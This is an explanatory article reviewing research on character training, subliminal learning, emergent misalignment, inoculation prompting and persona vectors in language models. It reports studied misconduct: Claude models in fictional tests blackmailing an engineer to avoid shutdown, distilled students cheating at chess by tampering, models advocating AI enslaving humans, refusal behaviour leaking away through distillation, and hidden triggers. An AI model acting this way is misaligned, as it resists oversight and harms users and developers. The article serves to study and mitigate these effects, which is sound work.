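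Training on the "loving" constitution raised traits such as gentleness. It also lowered traits such as arrogance, which the constitution didn't need to mention. The three students became more alike, with the average rank correlation between their trait scores rising from 0.44 to 0.87.

The constitution probably accounts for much of this, but the three students also trained on answers from the same teacher, whose general style could have made them more alike. A fairer test would use a different teacher for each student.

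### Attempts to break the character

The next tests compared training with two methods that need less compute. One was a system prompt describing the character. The other was activation steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's hidden states as it generates text, pushing them toward a trait.

Maiya and colleagues added instructions to 500 ordinary prompts, such as to ignore any role-play and answer naturally. A small classifier then guessed which of the 11 personas had written each answer. Models with only a system prompt often reverted to sounding like a generic assistant. Steering preserved the persona well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. The trained models did best on average, and training on the self-descriptions and self-conversations helped.

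A model with a system prompt may drop the character because it is following its latest instruction. This is useful in a model meant to play many characters, so a low score here is a fault only if the developer wants the model to keep one character.

In another test, the original model wrote the first answer in a conversation and the trained model had to continue after the user said "Tell me more." The plain first answer could draw it out of character. The table gives the classifier's F1 score on the second answer, where 1 is perfect and random guessing among 11 personas would score about 0.09. It also shows how often GLM 4.5 Air judged the fully trained model's answers more coherent than those from other methods:

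| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in character, DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Stays in character, full training | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| More coherent than system prompt | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| More coherent than steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |
| More coherent than DPO only | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

Steering can push a trait too far. When asked about vaccines, the steered sarcastic Llama wrote in capitals and strung dozens of words together with hyphens, while the trained one wrote a readable but unkind reply. But the coherence figures may overstate how coherent the trained models are, because the judge was also their teacher and may have rated writing like its own too highly. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge this risk and recommend using human raters and other judges. Gemma's 56.5% against a system prompt could also be due to chance.

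### Did the models lose ability?

Maiya and colleagues tested three of the characters on five multiple-choice benchmarks and concluded that only the misaligned one caused notable losses. Some losses there were to be expected, because its constitution calls for subtly misleading answers. Their results on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, don't quite support the conclusion:

| Character | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
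|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.9 | 54.7 | 43.9 |
| Flourishing | 42.9 | 47.9 | 44.5 |
| Loving | 45.4 | 47.4 | 46.6 |
| Misaligned | 34.1 | 35.6 | 35.8 |

Qwen lost about 7 points with either benign character, and the standard errors are only about 1.2 points. It also gained more than 10 points on WinoGrande, a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns, so character may not have caused either change. MMLU scores changed little for the benign characters, but multiple-choice tests can miss errors that appear when a model answers in its own words, as the warmth study showed.

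There is no matching comparison with system prompts or steering on these benchmarks, but Maiya and colleagues cite earlier work in which stronger steering was associated with lower scores.

### Repeats with other characters and a larger model

*Teaching AI to Embody Characters* describes a partial replication on Llama 3.1 8B that used similar stages in a different order. It covered five characters, including a curious astrophysicist and a dry wit. The score for character fit rose from 0.57 to 0.79, and the share of adversarial prompts that broke the character fell from 65% to 35%. Scores for reasoning and authenticity fell slightly. The developer had planned 440 training runs but ran out of money after 47.

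The blogger mo, in a post also titled *Open Character Training*, trained sycophantic versions of Llama with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The smaller model agreed with a user who thought the Earth was flat, while the larger one praised the user's curiosity but kept to the facts. The larger model's trait scores changed less, with a rank correlation of 0.70 between scores before and after training, compared with 0.42 for the smaller model.

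This suggests that larger models are harder to change, but the evidence covers only one character and two models, with 2,000 contests per model instead of 25,000. More training might have changed the larger model just as much. The kind of model matters too. In *Opening the black box of character training* (2025), Lambert, who worked on the original paper, notes that Qwen's personality was harder to edit than Llama's or Gemma's. He found it generally easy to imprint a character, but hard to make the training data match the developer's intentions.

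### When preference training fails

DPO sometimes fails to teach even an obvious speaking style. In one set of experiments, all the preferred answers were in pirate speech and all the rejected ones were in normal English, yet a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model didn't learn to talk like a pirate. Lowering β produced some pirate speech, but the model also began to output long strings of brackets and asterisks.

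A likely reason is that pirate answers start out extremely improbable, so the loss can become small while they are still rare. A lower β pushes the model further, with more risk of damage. In another attempt, a larger Qwen3 model used pirate speech in about 60% of answers when the prompts also included an instruction to play a fictional character. This fits the explanation, because the instruction makes pirate speech more likely from the start. The extra SFT loss used by Maiya and colleagues should also help, because it keeps raising the probability of the in-character answer even when the margin is already large.

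Small datasets are another risk. *Foundry Training Results*, a log from a hobby project, records that standard DPO on about 200 pairs caused Gemma 3 27B's training to collapse.

In the same post, mo tried reinforcement learning with a reward model instead of DPO. The reward model was trained on pairs in which the teacher had written every preferred answer and the student every rejected one, so it could tell them apart by the teacher's style without recognising sycophancy. The trained model wrote short, repetitive answers, often with the same opening. When mo started from the ordinary assistant and held it closer to its original behaviour, the repetition disappeared, but the model was no longer sycophantic.

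Anthropic's 2024 method avoids this problem because Claude wrote all the answers it ranked, so a difference in rank is more likely to reflect the character.

### OpenCharacter: playing a character on request

In *OpenCharacter*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wanted a model that could play characters it had never seen in training. They had GPT-4o expand about 20,000 short descriptions from Persona Hub into profiles with a name, age, birthplace, appearance, experience and personality. They then gave each of 102,084 questions to three characters chosen at random, which produced about 306,000 answers.

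The profile stays in the system prompt during training, so the student learns to play a character on request.

The researchers made some answers by rewriting those in existing datasets and others by regeneration. For a fair comparison, they used the same questions, from the Alpaca and LIMA datasets, and the same teacher, Llama 3 70B. The student was Llama 3 8B. GPT-4o scored it from 1 to 5 on how well it played 200 new personas, and these are averages over five criteria:

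| Training answers | Starting from base model | Starting from assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | not tested | 4.62 |
| Rewritten | 4.21 | 4.37 |
| Regenerated | 4.64 | 4.66 |

Rewriting made the assistant worse at playing characters than it had been without this training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues blame the original answers, which came from early datasets and were often weak. Rewriting keeps those weaknesses and can add new ones. Most of the questions came from Alpaca, whose answers are also short, so the teacher had little to rewrite.

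The scores on individual criteria fit this explanation. For student models that started from the base model, the largest gap was in justifying the character's actions, where rewriting scored 3.98 and regeneration scored 4.89. When an old answer gives no reasons, there are none to carry over into the rewrite. The two methods scored almost the same on avoiding toxic text.

The gap might be much smaller with strong original answers, so the comparison doesn't show that rewriting is a bad way to add a character. Wang, Zhang and colleagues still recommend rewriting for a game or novel where the character must stick to invented facts, because a teacher model that answers from scratch could bring in real-world facts.

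Regeneration raised the assistant's score by only 0.04 points on this test, which could be chance. On a test with ten times as many questions, training on a larger set of regenerated answers raised its score from 4.45 to 4.52, about the same as GPT-4o's. The clearest gain was in linguistic habits, while consistency with the persona fell slightly.

### What each test measures

The OpenCharacter test puts the persona in the prompt and measures how well the model plays it. A model could get a perfect score and still return to its ordinary manner without the prompt. The tests by Maiya and colleagues remove the prompt or tell the model to drop its character, so they measure how much of the character remains by default. A model that can't stop being sarcastic might do well on these tests but very badly at playing a kindly nurse. Neither paper includes both kinds of test.

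A third property is whether a requested persona changes how well the model does its task. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) compares models across 16 personas. The accuracy of models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers varied less between personas, but these models could be less faithful to a requested character. A model told to be a kindergartener, for instance, can't both solve a hard maths problem and sound like a kindergartener, so steady accuracy across personas doesn't show that a model plays them well.

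### From chat to actions

Most of these tests take place in chat. When the models from *Open Character Training* write an email while carrying out a task with tools, their characters are much less recognizable. The persona classifier's F1 score drops from 0.86 or more on chat answers to between 0.29 and 0.55 on these emails. Models trained with DPO alone score even lower, at 0.18 to 0.26.

Anthropic saw a more serious version of this problem when Claude 4 models, acting as agents in fictional tests, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces this largely to gaps in the safety training, which had consisted mostly of ordinary chat.

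They first tried training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI faced a similar temptation and resisted it. This lowered the rate of misaligned behaviour only from 22% to 15%. They then tried prompt distillation, generating the transcripts with extra instructions about ethics. The answers included more reasoning about values, and the best set of instructions lowered the rate to about 3%.

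A smaller dataset worked even better, although it was much less like the test. It contained conversations in which Claude advised users facing ethical dilemmas. Claude drafted each answer, then revised it with the relevant part of its constitution in view. Training on the revised answers reduced the rate to about 1%, compared with 19% without the revision. *OpenCharacter* rewrote weak answers to change their style. Here Claude could also improve the advice itself, so the result may be due to better content as much as to character.

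In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its earlier constitution, a list of separate principles, with a long document that explains the reasons behind them. Claude uses the document to produce conversations, answers and rankings for training, and texts that teach its content. Lambert says in *Lecture 13* that a version of such a document was already in use in late 2025, when a researcher extracted long passages of it from a Claude model.

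Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs. Training on both cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, so a model can evidently learn facts about a character without fully adopting it.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show how such documents can affect later training. They trained two copies of a Llama base model on different sets of documents. One set explained a taste for certain cheeses by their low price, and the other by their link to America. They then trained both copies on the same conversations about cheese. The copy given the price explanation came to prefer cheaper art and transport, while the other took more pro-American positions on politics.

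### Does the character last?

A character that carries over to new situations may still be unstable or badly calibrated. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tested a trait with an exact target. Its constitutions described an agent that avoids large risks but still accepts good bets. The agent should choose a certain $40 over a 50% chance of $100, but a 75% chance of $600 over a certain $5. The teacher was a copy of the student with the constitution in its prompt, and it graded text the student generated.

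The Gemma students nearly matched their prompted teachers on the standard menus of gambles, while the Qwen students improved much less. When the researchers changed the format, such as by placing the decision inside a longer piece of work, the best Qwen students chose as intended 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for Qwen models trained directly on menus of gambles. The student figures come from the best of 12 constitutions, so they overstate how well the method typically works, and Gemma models trained on menus did at least as well as the Gemma students. The larger Gemma student was too cautious on every question near the point where the target agent would be indifferent.

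Statements such as "I am risk-averse" worked better on all four models than procedures for handling risky decisions. The amount of training mattered more than most details of the constitution.

Later training can also weaken a character. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but their reinforcement learning also rewarded harmless behaviour. According to *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), the wider evidence on whether such effects last is mixed.

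*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) tests the harder case, in which reinforcement learning rewards a model for breaking its constitution's rules. Of the two kinds of bad behaviour tested, character training slowed how quickly models learned one, but it didn't prevent either. Some of the character survived, and the models still cheated less than the original model on tasks unlike those in the new training. But when they gave harmful answers, their written reasoning usually included an argument that the rules didn't apply.

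## Experiments on traits that the training text does not state

In the character experiments, the training answers openly showed the character, so anyone who read them could have guessed the result. A student model can also pick up a trait that a reader would not find in the data. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In their main experiment, a teacher model instructed to love owls wrote lists of numbers, and a student trained on the lists came to prefer owls too.

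### A preference passed on through numbers

Nief, Fu and colleagues describe the usual procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). The teacher receives a system prompt telling it to love cats and think about them all the time. It then continues number sequences such as "378, 232, 489, 550". A program discards every answer that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators. The researchers then train the student, a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining answers without the system prompt. This is prompt distillation with questions that have nothing to do with the prompt. Finally, they ask the student 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?", 100 times each.

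The effect can be very large. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) used Qwen2.5-7B as both teacher and student, with 25,800 number sequences. The most affected student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time. Questions that ask for a one-word answer can miss a preference, because many students answered "Qwen" but mentioned their preferred animal in everyday answers.

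In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained a control student on numbers that the same model wrote under a neutral prompt. The student's hidden states barely shifted in the direction of the trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that shuffling the numbers within each answer destroys the effect. Shuffling leaves the same numbers in the data, so the student can't simply be reacting to a few numbers that the model associates with cats.

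The effect appears only for some traits and in some models. Cloud and colleagues found it in Qwen for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes but not for other animals. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports meaningful transfer from a prompted teacher in only one of four models, and none for a more complex bias, the belief that AI is superior to humans. The teacher and student usually have to come from the same base model. For example, the owl preference didn't pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

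Most of the digits contribute little to the transfer of the trait. A cat-loving teacher and an owl-loving one would write the same next token at most positions, and Schrodi and colleagues traced the transfer to the few "divergence tokens" where they would differ. As *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) recounts, training on these tokens alone preserves the effect, and leaving them out weakens it. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) compares several filters and finds that removing divergence tokens usually works best. But finding these tokens requires versions of the teacher with other biases, which someone who has only the finished dataset doesn't have.

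### A theorem about one small step

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a simple case in which the teacher and student start with identical weights. The teacher takes one small training step that lowers some loss, for example by making "cat" more likely. The student then takes one small step towards the teacher's outputs, on inputs of any kind. Under these conditions, the student's step can't move it away from the teacher. To a first approximation, it therefore can't raise the loss that the teacher's step lowered, even though the student never trained on that loss.

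The proof is short if the student minimises the squared difference between the outputs. Let J be a table of how fast each output changes with each weight. After the teacher's step, its outputs differ from the student's by about Jd. A training step of size η then changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJd, and the overlap between this change and the teacher's is

d · (ηJᵀJd) = η|Jd|²

A square can't be negative, so the two changes never point in opposite directions.

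In a simple model with two weights, a and b, both starting at 0, the liking for cats equals a and the output on a number task equals a + b. If the teacher's training raises a to 0.1, its number output also rises to 0.1. Training a student with the same starting point to match that output changes both weights equally, raising each to 0.05. The student then matches the teacher on numbers and has half of the teacher's liking for cats. The shared starting point matters because in a different model the number output might equal b − a, and matching 0.1 would then lower a to −0.05, making the student like cats less.

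The theorem also covers only a single small step, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that it doesn't guarantee the same direction over a long training run. The transfer is zero if the chosen inputs don't reveal the teacher's change at all (Jd = 0). The theorem also assumes that the student matches the teacher's full outputs, whereas instruction datasets contain only sampled text. A system prompt doesn't change the teacher's weights, so strictly speaking the theorem doesn't apply to a teacher prompted to love cats. It fits a teacher fine-tuned to have that preference, which Cloud and colleagues also tested.

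Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, examined longer training in a small image classifier with ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits. The student, with the same starting weights, learned only to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. It then recognised 55% of real digits on average, compared with about 10% for guessing. It had seen no digits and none of the teacher's digit probabilities during training, whereas the student in Hinton's experiment with the missing 3s had seen both for the other digits.

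The student's updates pointed slightly towards better digit recognition on 78% of steps, though the average cosine similarity was only 0.0075. This small but steady component was evidently enough for the student to learn to recognise digits. When Kitkana and Arora removed it from each update, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the spare outputs as well as before.

For language models, Blank and colleagues offer an explanation that also covers prompted teachers. They measured how a trait prompt shifts the model's hidden states h, on average over many questions x:

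v = mean of [h(trait prompt, x) − h(neutral prompt, x)]

Adding v to the model without any prompt produced numbers that passed on the trait. Removing v while keeping the prompt eliminated nearly all of the transfer. Training on the numbers gave the student a shift similar to v, and undoing that shift removed over half of the trait. So the student seems to permanently learn the shift that the prompt caused temporarily in the teacher. Unrelated models represent cats in different directions, which would explain why transfer between them is weak.

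### Does the effect depend on LoRA?

Nief and colleagues argued in June 2026 that subliminal learning is a by-product of LoRA, the small set of added weights that most of these experiments train. In their tests on Qwen, the effect was strongest at middle LoRA ranks, such as 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and it disappeared when they trained all the model's weights.

The effect also depended on the system prompt. Their results for wolves at rank 32 show how often the student's answer contained "wolf":

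| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |
| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |

A student trained with the Qwen prompt scored 50.4% with that prompt and 12.9% without it, compared with a baseline of 8.9%. The 12.9% may include almost no transfer, since a student trained with the ChatGPT prompt scored about the same without a prompt. When Nief and colleagues switched on the add-on only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt, they recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles. The student had apparently tied the preference to a word that appeared in every training example.

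Feng and colleagues showed in November that the peak at middle ranks came from the training settings. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate (the size of each training step) for every rank, but low ranks need much larger steps. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose. Full fine-tuning on the same 25,800 sequences produced a student that named the cat only 3% of the time, but full fine-tuning on 500,000 sequences also transferred the preference strongly. LoRA therefore makes the effect easier to get but isn't necessary for it.

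More passes through a small dataset didn't have the same effect as more examples. High-rank students showed a weaker preference after 40 passes through 10,000 sequences than after two passes through 25,800. Feng and colleagues suggest that a student can memorise a small dataset, but that with a large one, learning the bias behind the numbers is simpler than memorising them. They chose the learning rate that gave the strongest preference in each case, so their figures show how large the effect can get rather than what a typical developer would see. They also tested students with the same system prompt as in training, so their results don't challenge the finding about context.

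Cloud and colleagues found strong, consistent transfer when they fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's service, but this result remains unexplained. OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its method, so outside researchers can't tell whether the service adjusts all the weights or trains a small add-on. Ibrahim and colleagues described it as adjusting all the weights. If they were right, GPT-4o took on the preference under the kind of training that worked worst for Qwen. The results would be less surprising if the service trained a small add-on.

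### Ordinary answers can carry hidden traits too

Few developers train assistants on random numbers, so experiments with ordinary instructions are more relevant to them. In phantom transfer, a teacher model with a hidden preference for something, such as the United Kingdom, answers instructions from the Alpaca dataset. Word rules and an LLM judge then remove every answer that seems to refer to the thing it prefers. According to Feng and colleagues, students trained on the remaining answers still pick up the preference, even when they come from a different base model. Later work found that the filtered answers keep faint traces of the preference, which people and LLM judges can often spot. Phantom transfer may therefore be mostly ordinary learning from very weak hints that the filters missed.

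In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether skills can pass the same way. They trained a teacher to count letters and had it answer 11,000 unrelated Alpaca instructions. After removing anything about letters or spelling, they trained a student on the answers. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, or to 59.8% when they trained only the attention layers of both models. A control student trained on the untrained model's answers to the same instructions scored 26.6%.

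They also passed on conditional behaviour through number sequences. One teacher had learned to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student answered in French for 23.5% of these prompts, and never for prompts with men's names. Another teacher cheated at a chess task by tampering with the game. Its student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, up from 10.9%.

In these two experiments, the student matched the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each position, rather than learning only from sampled text. In another test, the teacher had learned to predict the outputs of a small, randomly generated network. When a student matched the teacher's probabilities on unrelated text, its predictions explained 38% of the variation in those outputs, but when a student trained on sampled text, its predictions explained none. Letter counting did transfer through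 sampled text, so whether a student needs the probabilities depends on the trait.

Safety can leak away in a similar fashion. Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, weakened the tendency of two 7-billion-parameter teachers to refuse harmful requests by altering their hidden states. The teachers then answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and students trained on the answers. The table shows how often each model complied with 100 harmful requests:

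| Strength of the alteration | Llama 2 teacher | Llama 2 student | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| 0.10 | 14% | 1% | 23% | 12% |
| 0.15 | 45% | 5% | 59% | 25% |
| 0.20 | 94% | 25% | 83% | 41% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 33% | 92% | 60% |

Konig and colleagues expressed this as a share by dividing the student's rise by the teacher's. The share was (60 − 6)/(92 − 4), or 0.61, for Qwen at the highest strength and 0.32 for Llama. The students had the same starting weights as their teachers, and all used LoRA. Konig and colleagues didn't alter the teachers in random directions as a control, so some of the effect could come from altering the teacher in any direction. The altered teachers may also have written fewer warnings, which would be a visible cue rather than a hidden one.

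Training on data that looks safe can also make a student less safe. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, trained three students on about 28,000 answers, mostly refusals, that OpenAI's o1-mini had given to harmful requests in ten languages. On a separate test, the share of unsafe answers rose from 5.0% to 21.6% for Gemma 2 2B and from 5.7% to 8.3% for Qwen3 8B. The rise for Llama 3 8B was smaller and could be chance. An LLM judge classed a third of the teacher's answers as borderline, meaning safe but close to harmful material, and removing these reduced or reversed the damage. The students evidently didn't copy a hidden trait, since the teacher was safer than any of them.

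### Emergent misalignment

In subliminal learning, the data seem unrelated to the trait, whereas in emergent misalignment, data that are plainly bad in one narrow way lead the student to behave badly in general. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw, with no comment or warning. The trained model wrote insecure code over 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some answers recommended that AIs enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers, while a trained GPT-4.1 gave them about 50% of the time.

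Secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the student responds to the intention behind the answers, which is malicious when the assistant slips flaws into a user's code but helpful when it supplies them for a lesson.

The researchers also applied this idea to number sequences. GPT-4o wrote 14,927 sequences under a system prompt to be evil and misaligned, and they then removed the prompt from the training data. A student model trained on the numbers gave some misaligned answers, mostly when the test questions had the same format as the training data. Numbers written without the prompt, or under a prompt to be helpful, had almost no such effect. The trait wasn't fully hidden, because the numbers written under the evil prompt often included 666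 and 911.

The 20% figure depends on the questions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note that the original team picked those eight questions because the answers were interesting, and that the rate on 48 questions chosen in advance was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein built a test with 240 sentence openings and counted a model as affected only if training on insecure code made it significantly worse than training on secure code. GPT-4o was affected again. Of 12 open models, two were affected in both training runs, three in one and seven in neither. The two affected in both runs were the largest assistants, with 235 and 671 billion parameters.

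Insecure code may only weakly trigger misalignment in smaller models. Betley and colleagues cite work on models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, in which training on bad medical, financial or sports advice led to misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found some misalignment even after training on harmless answers that expressed odd tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos.

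Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. Stopping training early avoided detectable misalignment in all seven affected runs, and the models kept 93% of the coding skill on average. Betley and colleagues had doubted that this would work, because their Qwen model's coding skill kept improving as its misalignment grew. The two results are compatible if models gain only a little of the skill after misalignment begins. A rare but serious fault could remain after early stopping, because misalignment counted as detectable only if it caused a statistically significant difference in 720 answers.

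The length of the training answers can mislead researchers. *An Emergent Mirage*, a 2026 paper on the robustness of emergent misalignment, describes an experiment in which a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once. Much of this apparent recovery depended on answer length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the model misaligned and then aligned again. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause of emergent misalignment as still contested. One explanation is that training strengthens a malicious character the model already contains.

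### Screening data with persona vectors

If a trait corresponds to a direction in a model's hidden states, a developer might be able to detect the trait before training. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors for this kind of use in 2025. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) explains that researchers prompt a model to show a trait and then to suppress it. The persona vector is the difference between the model's average hidden states in the two cases. Activation steering can strengthen the trait by adding this vector or weaken the trait by subtracting it.

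To screen a dataset, the developer compares each answer y with the answer y′ that the student would have written to the same question x. The average difference along the persona vector is

ΔP = (1/N) Σ [h(x, y) − h(x, y′)] · v/|v|

where h is the average hidden state over an answer. Suppose the vector is for flattery. If the dataset's answers average 4.2 along it and the student's own answers average 1.2, ΔP is 3.0, and training should make the student more flattering. A score near zero predicts little change. Subtracting the student's own answers matters because some questions, such as requests for praise, lead to flattering answers from any model.

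*Where is the Mind?* reports that persona vectors predict and control the personality changes from narrow fine-tuning. Two related tests suggest how well hidden states can predict the result of training. Blank and colleagues added the vectors for 16 animals to untrained models and measured how often each model then named the animal. For Qwen, this frequency correlated at 0.75 with how often a student picked up the same preference from numbers. Preferences for the four animals whose vectors had no effect all failed to transfer. This method predicts which traits can pass to a student, but doesn't test whether a given dataset contains one. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's hidden states on the test questions, recorded before any narrow training, could help predict its alignment scores afterwards, though they describe these signals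 as potential ones.

A screen of this kind requires the developer to choose the traits in advance, and few would think to check a list of numbers for a love of cats. Averaging over whole answers may also dilute a signal that sits in a few tokens. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* reports that five tokens per sequence carried about 70% of the measurable difference between biased and neutral prompts.

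Looking for a trait after training is easier. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares a model's hidden states on the first few tokens of unrelated web text before and after fine-tuning. When the researchers added this difference to the cat-loving student's hidden states, the student wrote a joke about a barista and a physicist that mentioned a "cozy cat coffee". Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of these traces. This suggests that the models in such experiments may be poor stand-ins for assistants trained on broad datasets, whose traits could be harder to find.

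### Keeping the instruction in the training data

Prompt distillation removes the instruction so that the behaviour becomes a default. Inoculation prompting instead adds an instruction, to keep an unwanted trait from becoming a default. Tan and colleagues add to the training examples a system prompt that calls for the trait, and then test the student without that prompt.

In one simple experiment, every answer to a set of maths questions was in Spanish and in capital letters, and GPT-4.1 learned both habits from training on them. When the same answers were paired with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" during training, the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When they were paired with a prompt about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with ordinary lettering.

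The loss helps explain this. Suppose the student gives a Spanish opening a probability of 0.01 without a prompt. The loss on that opening is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, and training has to change the model a great deal to lower it. With the Spanish prompt, the probability might already be 0.95 and the loss about 0.05, so the model has almost nothing left to learn about Spanish. It still has to learn the capitals, because it still gives them a low probability.

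The same method reduced emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets, including the insecure code. The students still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code, but gave far fewer misaligned answers to other questions. Betley's control with the classroom request probably worked for the same reason, because the request already explained the flaws. Tan and colleagues also found early signs that inoculation can reduce subliminal learning.

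The content of the extra prompt matters. Tan and colleagues tested a prompt with similar wording that didn't mention the flaws in the code, and it didn't prevent misalignment. Adding just any prompt is therefore not enough, even though Nief and colleagues had shown that a trait can fade when the system prompt changes. Even small changes in content can make a difference, as prompts that mentioned malice worked better than ones that mentioned only evil.

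Inoculation hides a trait more than it removes it. Inoculated models still misbehaved under some system prompts, including a short one about the security of their code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a related experiment in which inoculation made two of six models more willing to carry out explicit requests for the behaviour it was meant to prevent. A developer also needs some idea of what to inoculate against, though it can be vague. Tan and colleagues made misaligned behaviour depend on a secret trigger, and a prompt saying only that the model behaves unusually when it sees an unusual token made the trigger much less effective.

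## Evidence from the training pipelines of released models

Most experiments on hidden traits added a small amount of training to an existing model. Companies train their assistants on much broader data and usually add reinforcement learning afterwards, which could remove traits the model picked up from its fine-tuning data. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* (2026), a study of two released models, suggests that later training changes less than one might expect.

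### Gemini with and without its later training

Google DeepMind's interpretability team trained the base models of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only on Gemini's own SFT data. They compared these models with the released versions, which had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning.

One group of tests posed ethical dilemmas and recorded how often the model chose badly and how often it noticed it was being tested. Others measured unsafe answers to harmful requests and refusals of harmless requests that only look harmful. In a programming task, the model had to make an algorithm faster without editing the file that timed it, and a judge looked for cheating. The team also ran both versions on 50,000 anonymised prompts from users of Google's AI Studio. The two versions scored about the same throughout, so the team concluded that pretraining and SFT together account for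 most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties.

Google DeepMind limits this conclusion to Gemini and thinks it may not hold for future versions. The team also warns that many of the problems the LLM judge flagged in the user prompts were probably false alarms, which can make two models look more alike than they are. For example, if the judge wrongly flags 5% of answers from each model, true rates of 0.1% and 0.2% become roughly 5.1% and 5.2%.

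Readers of the post raised other objections. One suggested that Google's reinforcement learning for safety might be weak, in which case a company with better methods could get a very different result. Another asked how the base models score with no SFT. Without that figure, the comparison can't separate the effect of SFT from that of pretraining.

Reinforcement learning may also affect the new model indirectly. If an earlier Gemini model wrote some of the SFT answers after its own reinforcement learning, the new model could learn the resulting behavior by imitating those answers.

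### Three habits and four sets of answers

Developers often try to remove an unwanted trait by deleting the training answers that show it. Google DeepMind's June 2026 follow-up, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, reported that this often works surprisingly poorly. The team studied three habits that Gemini has after SFT but other models lack.

The first is date confusion, in which Gemini doubts that the year is 2026. The team gave it 800 requests to summarise documents dated 2026 and counted how often it doubted the date in its reasoning or answer. The second is blackmail, which they measured with a modified version of the fictional scenario in which Claude models had threatened an engineer. The third is negative emotion. The team repeatedly told the model that it was wrong, and a judge rated the emotion in its replies from 0 to 10.

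To find the source of these habits, the team randomly sampled 10,000 prompts from the SFT data of Olmo 3, a model that doesn't show the habits after SFT. They paired the prompts with four sets of answers: Olmo's originals and new ones from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. They then trained the base model of Gemini 3 Flash on each set. The student and the prompts were the same every time, so differences between the results had to come from the answers.

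| Habit | With Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers | With Olmo's answers | Students compared with their teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date confusion | Persisted | Did not persist | Followed the teacher, at a lower rate |
| Blackmail | Persisted | Did not persist | Followed the teacher, at a higher rate |
| Negative emotion | Fell | Fell | Little effect of the teacher |

Student models of Kimi and GLM also tended to resemble their teachers in date confusion and blackmail, so the effect isn't limited to answers from Gemini or Olmo.

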